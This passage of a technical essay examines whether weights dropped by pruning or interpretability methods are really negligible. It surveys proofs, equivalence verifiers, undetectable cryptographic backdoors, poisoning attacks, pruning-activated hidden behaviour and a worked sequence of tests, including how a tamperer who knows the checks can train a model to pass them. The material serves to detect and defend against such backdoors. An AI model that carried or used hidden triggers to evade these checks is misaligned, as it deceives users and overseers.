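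It also needs an L that is valid for every input and for all the weights between the original and pruned versions. The usual method finds the largest factor by which each layer can stretch a signal, then multiplies these factors together. If each of 30 layers can double the signal, the product is about a billion, even if no real input is doubled at every layer. Evans and Tanner acknowledge this exponential growth, although their bound stayed fairly close to the smallest successful changes in a ten-layer test network.

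### Proofs built from an explanation

Knowing how a particular network works can tighten a bound. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The transformers do this by attending much more strongly to larger numbers and copying the number they attend to.

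A computer can test all of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs to establish the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. Gross and colleagues wanted to prove nearly as much with far less computation, which would be necessary for a model with too many inputs to list. In their proofs, they assume that the unexplained parts take the most damaging values within proven limits, then count the inputs that the network must still get right. They call this pessimal ablation. It resembles adversarial ablation, except that the proof covers the worst case even if no search would find it.

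| Proof | Accuracy guaranteed | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Separate the network's paths and check combinations of up to three numbers | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Avoid checking combinations of three | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Also approximate the attention scores and the direct path by a few directions | 61.0% | 2²¹ |
| Also bound the attention error without multiplying out its matrices | 28.3% | 2²¹ |

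The networks are the same in every row, so the falling figures reflect what each proof can establish, not what the networks do. Some of the network parts responsible for the fall look negligible in an ordinary ablation test. For example, zeroing the position-dependent part of the attention scores changed average accuracy from 99.92% to 99.93%.

Much of the difficulty is that small errors compound. The main part of the attention scores is a product of four matrices. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, a single direction dominates this product, with a factor of about 7,440, compared with 15 for the next. They separated out the leading directions of each matrix and treated the rest as error. The table lists several limits on how much this error can change the difference between two attention scores, before the usual scaling.

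| How the limit is obtained | Limit |
|---|---|
| Multiply the four remainders and inspect the result | 1.85 |
| Use the largest stretching factor of their product | 10.7 |
| Multiply the largest stretching factors of the four remainders | 43 |
| Multiply their overall sizes (the root of the summed squared entries) | 2,732 |

The last two methods assume that each matrix sends its output in exactly the direction that the next one stretches most. The real matrices don't line up like this, but this has to be proved, and the direct way is to multiply them. A more specialised inequality gave 5.67 with some multiplication and 97 with none.

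Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't compound. If they are right, a sparse account of a network may be correct even though nobody can prove it without a lot of computation. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens, which would give up protection against weights deliberately arranged to hide computation.

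The remainders also had some structure. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders' entries with random values from the same distribution, the largest difference was typically 1.31, about four standard deviations below the value for the actual remainders.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to evaluate any causal explanation of a model, and cites later work on them by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues. Related work has since tried to certify circuits and feature dictionaries directly, using the same tools as an approach that compares a network with its pruned copy.

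### Checking a network against its pruned copy

Someone who has both the original network and the pruned one can try to prove that they agree. One standard is top-1 equivalence, which means that both networks give the same top answer for every input in a chosen set. *CEG4N* (2022) applies this standard to quantized networks. Another standard is epsilon-equivalence, which means that the networks' outputs never differ by more than a small amount, ε.

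Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues proved in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) that checking whether two networks are epsilon-equivalent is coNP-complete. If the networks' outputs differ by more than epsilon on some input, running both on that input confirms it quickly. But no known method can quickly prove in every case that no such input exists. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so 300 units allow up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, and the networks may differ by more than epsilon in only one of them.

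Verification can still justify some deletions. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (2021) notes that ordinary pruning does not guarantee that the smaller network resembles the original, and describes earlier work that used verification to remove dead neurons without changing the network's function. Verification is a much stronger check than recording which units stay inactive on test data, because a unit that responds to one rare pattern cannot be proved dead if the verified inputs include that pattern.

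Size is the main obstacle to an equivalence proof. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that complete verifiers, which always reach an answer given enough time, mostly failed to do so within ten minutes of processor time on networks with 896 neurons and about 50,000 connections. Those verifiers checked properties of one network, while an equivalence proof has to deal with two.

Later tools exploit the similarity between the two networks. VeryDiff, introduced in *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024), analyses the differences between them instead of analysing each one separately. On pruned networks that classify particle collisions at CERN, it was typically more than 300 times as fast as a leading general-purpose verifier. It can also limit the guarantee to confident answers, which avoids the problem of margins near zero and lets a proof cover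 a large part of the input space.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, extended this kind of proof to circuits in image models. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at fixed values in the copy, and gave both the same input. A verifier then had to prove that the two outputs stay close for every input within a small distance of chosen images. They also certified circuits while letting the omitted parts take any values they could take on a whole region of inputs. Circuits found by testing sampled inputs could stop matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

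For language models, proofs so far cover one layer at a time. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) bounds the difference between GPT-2's layers and the sparse autoencoders and transcoders that stand in for them. The bounds cover a region around each sentence that includes versions with synonyms swapped in. In layer 1, the autoencoder's error was typically proved to be below 1 in every coordinate. GPT-2's residual stream has 768 coordinates, so an error just under 1 in every coordinate would have a length of nearly 28.

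The gap grew in later layers. Deliberate attacks also found larger errors there, so the growth was not only a result of conservative proofs. Retraining the layer 6 autoencoder with verification in mind lowered its certified error by about 90%. But Ladner and Althoff could guarantee a place among the strongest features throughout the region for only two or three of a sentence's 20 strongest. Some of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its next-token prediction for 21% of sentences when one word was replaced with a synonym.

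Ladner and Althoff write that these verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, so they constructed the region separately at each layer instead of following it through the network. No one seems to have published a proof that a whole language model of ordinary size agrees with its pruned copy over a useful range of inputs.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Larger computers and better verifiers would not remove every obstacle. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable, meaning that no test with a realistic amount of computation can distinguish the tampered model from an untampered one noticeably better than guessing.

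One construction can hide a backdoor in any model from an observer who can only run the model. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a string that is easy to verify but infeasible to forge without a secret key. An input with a valid signature triggers the backdoor, and an observer without the key has no realistic chance of finding such an input. Someone who can read the weights might still notice the added check.

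Another construction withstands inspection of the weights and the training data, but it applies only to particular training methods that use randomly chosen features. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers.

Both results limit what a general certification method can achieve, but neither depends on small weights or shows that every backdoor is undetectable. An efficient method that certified most honest models of the second kind and never certified a tampered one would be a detector of the kind the theorem rules out. Proofs about particular networks are still possible, especially if designers make those networks easy to verify.

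*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it, for tasks whose correct answers have a suitable mathematical structure. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f of the input. Then f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A user can choose r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract. Each input looks random on its own, so a trigger in x never reaches the model intact. If the model is accurate on nearly all random inputs, the result is very likely to be right. The correct continuation of a text has no known structure of this kind, so the method doesn't carry over to language models in general.

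An attacker's means of access also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can convey the trigger rule to a model only through its training labels. If training can learn the rule from the labelled examples, a defender with as many examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it either. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this argument. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

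However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which may be very hard to obtain. The result also does not cover attackers who write to the weights directly or control the randomness of training, as in the 2022 constructions. It concerns triggers in the input, so it does not apply to behaviour that pruning itself activates, as in the tampered chat models described earlier.

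## A sequence of checks for calling a component negligible

Proofs so far cover small networks or single layers, so most claims that a discarded part is negligible must rely on tests. A reduced model can pass several tests and still fail on an input that matters. The checks below are ordered roughly from least to most effort, and failing any one is enough to reject the claim as stated.

The checks all use one example, and its details and numbers are invented. A language model with 1 billion weights answers questions about medicines. To explain it, an engineer sets the 200 million smallest weights to zero and studies only the rest. On 10,000 ordinary questions, the average loss rises from 2.100 to 2.102 nats, so the engineer calls the deleted weights negligible.

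### State the claim and the inputs it covers

The engineer needs a claim that specifies the deleted weights, the value that replaces them, the inputs, and the change that would count as a failure, because no test can establish that the weights "do nothing". For example, the claim might be that setting the 200 million smallest weights to zero leaves the model's safety warnings in place on every question that a patient or nurse might plausibly ask. This claim covers every input of interest, so the average loss alone can't support it.

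The choice of inputs can change the result. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimated how often language models give extremely long or repetitive answers. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution. They built the prompts from random points in another model's token space and warn against reading the estimates as rates in real use.

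### Rank by more than one score

A weight's magnitude doesn't reflect the size of its input, so the engineer should also rank the weights by a score that does, such as Wanda's, and separately test any that rank low on only one of the two measures. In the example, nearly all of the 200 million weights rank low on both.

Agreement between scores can be weaker evidence than it seems. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* points out that if a layer's inputs are uncorrelated, SparseGPT's score is roughly the square of Wanda's, so both scores rank weights in the same order. A different kind of score, such as Turner and colleagues' estimate of each virtual weight's effect on predictions, adds more evidence.

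### Compare with random deletion

Two random deletions are useful comparisons. The first removes as many weights as the deletion being tested. In the example, deleting 200 million weights at random raises the loss to 3.4 nats, so the ranking did pick out weights that matter less than most.

The second control deletes enough randomly chosen weights to disturb each layer's output by the same amount as deleting the small weights. Randomly chosen weights are larger, so this takes far fewer of them, about 4 million here. Over 20 random draws, the loss rises by 0.001 to 0.004 nats. Deleting the small weights raises it by 0.002, which is within that range, so there is no sign yet that the small weights store anything in particular. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) compares magnitude and activation-based methods with random pruning, but many pruning studies have no such control.

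### Measure worst cases and separate behaviours

Average accuracy doesn't show changes that cancel out, so the engineer should compare the two models' answers question by question. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers between right and wrong while overall accuracy fell by less than 2%. If 6% of answers become wrong and 5% become right, accuracy falls by only one point, but 11% of the answers have changed.

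One very large quantity can also dominate an average. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations, but nearly all of that variance lay along a single direction. They left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

The form of a test matters too, because a multiple-choice test alone can miss damage from pruning. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes pruned models that could still pick the right answer from a list but no longer produced it when asked directly. The first token of the right answer had often dropped from first to third or fourth in the model's ranking.

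A reduced model can have lower divergence than another and still reproduce the full model's answers less well. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of equally large circuits on their average KL divergence from the full model and on how well they reproduced its answers on new prompts. Among circuits that four automated methods found, the one with lower divergence reproduced the answers less well in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs. The rate depended heavily on the type of ablation. For circuits that Geng and colleagues had edited themselves, on a task about years, it was 4.4% with resampling and 53.4% with zero ablation.

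Testing behaviours separately makes each estimate less precise. The pruned Llama model that von Rad and colleagues tested kept 73% of its instruction-following score, with a confidence interval of 52% to 94%.

In the example, the engineer sorts the 10,000 questions by how far the two models' answers diverge. The largest divergence is 0.4 nats, and on that question both models give the same advice. No warnings are missing from the answers to the 600 questions about combining medicines either.

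### Work out what a clean sample can rule out

Suppose the reduced model fails on a share p of all inputs. The chance that n independent inputs all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

If 10,000 questions produce no failures, the true failure rate could therefore still be 3 in 10,000. If the 600 questions about combinations produce none, the rate for combinations could still be 1 in 200. Even after a million prompts without a failure, the rate could be 3 per million, which is 300 failures a day in a service that answers 100 million questions a day.

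The same arithmetic applies to the size of errors. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, calculate that 59 random inputs are enough to bound the 95th percentile of a circuit's error with 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is about 0.05. They also combined each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts, but caution that the resulting million pairs are not independent and suggest counting them as 1,000 trials.

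The bound covers only inputs drawn the same way as the sample. A test on a million clean prompts can miss a trigger phrase that ordinary users never type, even if the phrase works every time an attacker types it.

Better sampling methods can measure rarer events. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates harmful-answer probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ruling out such a rate with ordinary sampling would take 30,000 answers with none harmful. The paper's method samples from a deliberately less safe version of the model and reweights the answers to match the original. But it measures how answers to a known prompt vary, so it can't find an unknown trigger.

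Eshra and colleagues split a rare event into a chain of more common ones. They take the most extreme part of a sample, generate variations that are at least as extreme, and repeat. If each round keeps a tenth, three rounds reach a level with probability 0.1³, or 0.001. If 20 of 100 inputs at that level are failures, the estimated failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. The method needed as few as 200 evaluations. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar chain for probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. To test whether a component is negligible, the engineer could use the divergence between the two models to measure how extreme an input is. This works only if the divergence grows gradually as inputs get closer to a failure.

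### Restore and remove the discarded part in pieces

Restoring deleted weights in groups can show which of them caused a failure, as the reinsertion experiment with the tampered chat models did. It can also reveal cancellation when no failure is known. Each restored group should bring the reduced model closer to the full one. If a group moves the reduced model further away, it was probably balancing another group.

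Restoration can also show whether the test itself caused a result. Geng and colleagues put selected signals from the intact model back into circuits that the divergence score had ranked wrongly. This reversed the ranking in 96 of 100 selected cases, so the artificial replacement values had partly caused the wrong rankings.

The engineer should then remove random subsets of the discarded part, and also search for the subsets whose removal does the most damage, as Braun and colleagues did. Removing parts only one at a time can also make dispensable parts look essential. In a toy network that Hadad and colleagues describe, two identical parts cancel, so removing either one alone changes the output even though the network needs neither.

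In the example, the reduced model passes all of these tests. But the tests all use the same 10,000 questions, so they can't reveal a failure on any other question.

### Search for inputs on which the models disagree

A search over inputs leaves both models unchanged and looks for the input x that maximises their disagreement. For language models, a natural measure is the KL divergence

D(x) = Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)),

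where p(t) and q(t) are the probabilities that the full and reduced models give to the next token t. If the full model gives "no" 90% and "yes" 10%, and the reduced model gives 80% and 20%, D is 0.04 nats. If the reduced model reverses the full model's probabilities, D is 1.76 nats. For longer answers, the search should use the largest value at any token, because an average over 200 tokens would shrink 1.76 to 0.009.

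The simplest version is to sample many inputs and examine the worst ones. In 2024, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso did this for three published circuits, replacing the activations outside each circuit with activations from other prompts. The table shows the divergence in nats.

| Task | Mean | 99th percentile | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a sentence with the right name | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
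| Naming the next parameter of a Python function | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Completing a year with a later one | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The inputs on which the name circuit did worst looked ordinary. In one, Sean gives a basketball to someone, and the full model correctly predicts "Tiffany" while the circuit ranks "them" higher. Many of the others involved a kiss or a necklace, which suggests that parts of the model outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts.

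The averages in the table are high partly because the replacement prompts could differ from the original in every detail. When the replacements differed only in the ways the circuits' discoverers had allowed, the averages fell, but the worst case for the name circuit was still more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. A large divergence does not always mean that the circuit is faulty. In the year task, for example, a year ending in 94 leaves only five possible later endings, while a replacement prompt ending in 01 allows almost any. Even in the ten worst cases for that task, the circuit's top answer matched the full model's.

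A directed search uses each result to choose the next input. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications*, built one that needs only the models' outputs:

1. Take an image that both models classify alike, and change it slightly by adding noise, blurring it or altering pixels.
2. Stop if the two models now give different labels.
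3. Otherwise, score the image. The score is 1,000 times the difference between the models' top probabilities, plus 1 if the pair of outputs is unlike any seen before. Keep the image if it scores at least as high as the best so far.
4. Choose the next kind of change, favouring those that have most often raised the score, and repeat.

When the difference rises from 0.020 to 0.025, the score rises from 20 to 25. The extra point for new outputs encourages exploration and matters only when two images are nearly tied.

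Tian and colleagues tested 21 pairs of original and compressed networks by searching for inputs on which the two disagreed, and they found one from each of the 500 starting images. Three of the quantized networks disagreed with their originals on at most 0.62% of ordinary test images, but the search took only 30 to 117 attempts on average. For six pruned networks, it took 4 to 23, even though three of these were more accurate than their originals.

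Even a tiny deletion can change the label where the margin is close to zero, so a disagreement between the two models does not show that the deleted weights held hidden behaviour. The disagreement is more serious if both models are confident, the input is plausible, and the search finds nothing comparable after a random deletion that causes an equal disturbance.

Ordinary adversarial attacks are poor at exposing disagreements between a compressed network and its original, because they are designed to find inputs that fool one model. Tian and colleagues made 10,000 such images for each of three compressed networks, and an average of only 19 produced a disagreement. *DiffGAN* (2024) is a later tool for generating images on which two networks disagree.

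Text can't be changed by tiny amounts, so a search has to replace words or tokens. If the engineer has access to the weights, they can use gradients to find replacements that are likely to raise the divergence, then run both models to see which do. An unrestricted search tends to produce gibberish, so the engineer should allow only replacements that keep the question within the stated claim. Someone also has to read the results. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, looked for the tokens on which two language models disagreed most, and found mainly differences in formatting.

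In the example, the engineer starts from 500 questions and varies the medicines, doses and patients. One question about a painkiller has a divergence of 0.01 nats. Adding an antidepressant raises it to 0.05, and after trying others, the engineer finds one that raises it to 1.9. The full model's output includes a warning against this last combination, but the reduced model's output describes it as safe.

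The claim about every plausible question is therefore false. Such a question comes up once in 200,000, so a sample of 10,000 had a 95% chance of missing it. Even if the loss rises by 4 nats on each of these questions, the average rises by only 0.00002 nats, so the deleted weights are still negligible on average. The engineer can now return to the restoration check with a known failure, and finds that putting back 8 million small weights in one layer restores the warning.

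If a search finds no serious disagreement, none was within reach of its starting points, permitted changes and budget. The search also needs partly correct inputs to raise the divergence between the models. Suppose the models seriously disagree only when three particular words from a vocabulary of 50,000 appear in the right order. If each correct word raises the divergence a little, the search can find them one at a time in at most 150,000 attempts. If the divergence rises only when all three are in place, there are 125 trillion sequences to try, which would take about four years at a million per second. A report of a failed search should therefore state how the search ran and what kinds of planted behaviour it can find.

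### Apply a bound where one exists

A margin bound or a verifier can cover inputs that no search has tried. Of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues found by sampling, only 9.5% to 46.5%, depending on the data set, matched the full network throughout a small neighbourhood of the images. All the circuits found with a verifier did, and they were only slightly larger. But on one set of photographs, finding each circuit took 50 minutes with the verifier and a quarter of a second with sampling.

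Hadad and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, a circuit certified against changes to both the input and the omitted parts stays faithful when any combination of those parts is restored. The restoration and subset tests can only sample these combinations. In the example, no existing verifier could handle the whole model, so the engineer would have to report that this check was unavailable.

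### Test the checks with a positive control

A positive control is a known, harmless behaviour that someone plants in the part the method would discard. If the checks don't find it, their failure to find other behaviour is weak evidence that none is there.

An engineer could test the checks by adapting the training procedure in *Fewer Weights, More Problems*. The engineer would freeze all but the 200 million smallest weights and train those to end an answer with the marker word "heron" whenever a question mentions a certain invented town. A penalty on KL divergence would keep other answers close to the original model's. Training can make small weights larger, so the engineer must confirm that the interpretation method still discards them, and that the marker appears in the full model's answers but not in the reduced model's. A colleague who doesn't know the marker would then run the checks.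 Repeating the test with common, rare and password-like triggers would give a detection rate for each.

No published study seems to have tested such checks by planting a harmless behaviour in the discarded part. The tampered chat models come close, since their low-scoring weights held a known safeguard, but their makers built them to demonstrate an attack. *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour* (2026) describes a sparse edit that greatly improved a model's mathematics. The same edit could also make the model emit a harmless marker on chosen prompts and rarely on others. The marker behaviour was in the edit, not in weights an explanation would drop, but the result shows that a small, useful change can hide a second behaviour.

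Positive controls have exposed gaps in related methods. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of the known features in the more realistic artificial data. Kempf and colleagues tested two methods that describe how models differ by comparing their answers. Both methods found that one fine-tuned model gave risky financial advice, but neither found that another model assumed its user was a woman, because this assumption never showed in its answers to the test prompts.

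The control also needs testing. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) began with 13 models from *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of models with planted behaviours. It kept only the seven that showed their behaviour on more than half of the trigger prompts and clearly more often than the unmodified model.

The checks also need a control for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), the team that prepared the models included three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to see whether the auditors would wrongly accuse them.

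### Match the checks to the threat

How much a pass is worth depends on whether someone may have arranged the weights, and on what that person knew.

| Check | No adversary | Tamperer does not know the method | Tamperer knows the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several scores, random deletion | Useful | Useful if the scores differ in kind | Weak |
| Averages, sampled worst cases | Strong for similar inputs | Miss rare triggers | Miss rare triggers |
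| Restoring and removing pieces | Strong on tested inputs | Strong once a triggering input is known | Strong once a triggering input is known |
| Search over inputs | Strong if disagreement grows gradually | Often useful | Weak, since the tamperer can remove the slope |
| Valid bound | Full force | Full force | Full force |
| Positive control | Measures what the checks miss | Needs realistic planted triggers | Needs a planter who tries to evade the checks |

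Without an adversary, the main danger is a rare but ordinary behaviour, such as the missing warning in the example. The best protection is to test important behaviours separately and search over plausible questions. Sampling bounds can be taken at face value in this case.

A tamperer who doesn't know the method may still plant an ordinary backdoor, and part of it may end up in the discarded weights by chance. Clean samples are then much less useful, because the tamperer chooses the trigger. Keeping the exact method secret gives only limited protection. The attackers in *Fewer Weights, More Problems* did not know which pruning method, sparsity or text sample a user would choose, but preparing for Wanda alone was usually enough.

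A tamperer who knows the method can run every check before releasing the model and keep training it until it passes. Fresh random prompts still give a valid bound on ordinary failures, because nobody can train against prompts that don't exist yet. But they give no evidence about whether the model has a secret trigger. A valid proof still holds for the inputs it covers, even if the tamperer chose the weights.

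Inspecting the weights can add some evidence. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 examined models with a few edited neurons, which they could run as well as read. Astra flagged 73% of the backdoored models and Opus flagged 56%. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra had only the weights. It picked the malicious member of a pair in 23 of 32 cases, where guessing would average 16, but never identified the trigger or the behaviour.

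If the engineer's model came from an untrusted source, passing all the feasible tests would not prove that the small weights are negligible. The engineer could run the reduced model in place of the full one, so that the deleted weights can't affect the output. The reduced model would need its own safety tests, since it might lack warnings that the full model gives, and the remaining weights could contain a backdoor.
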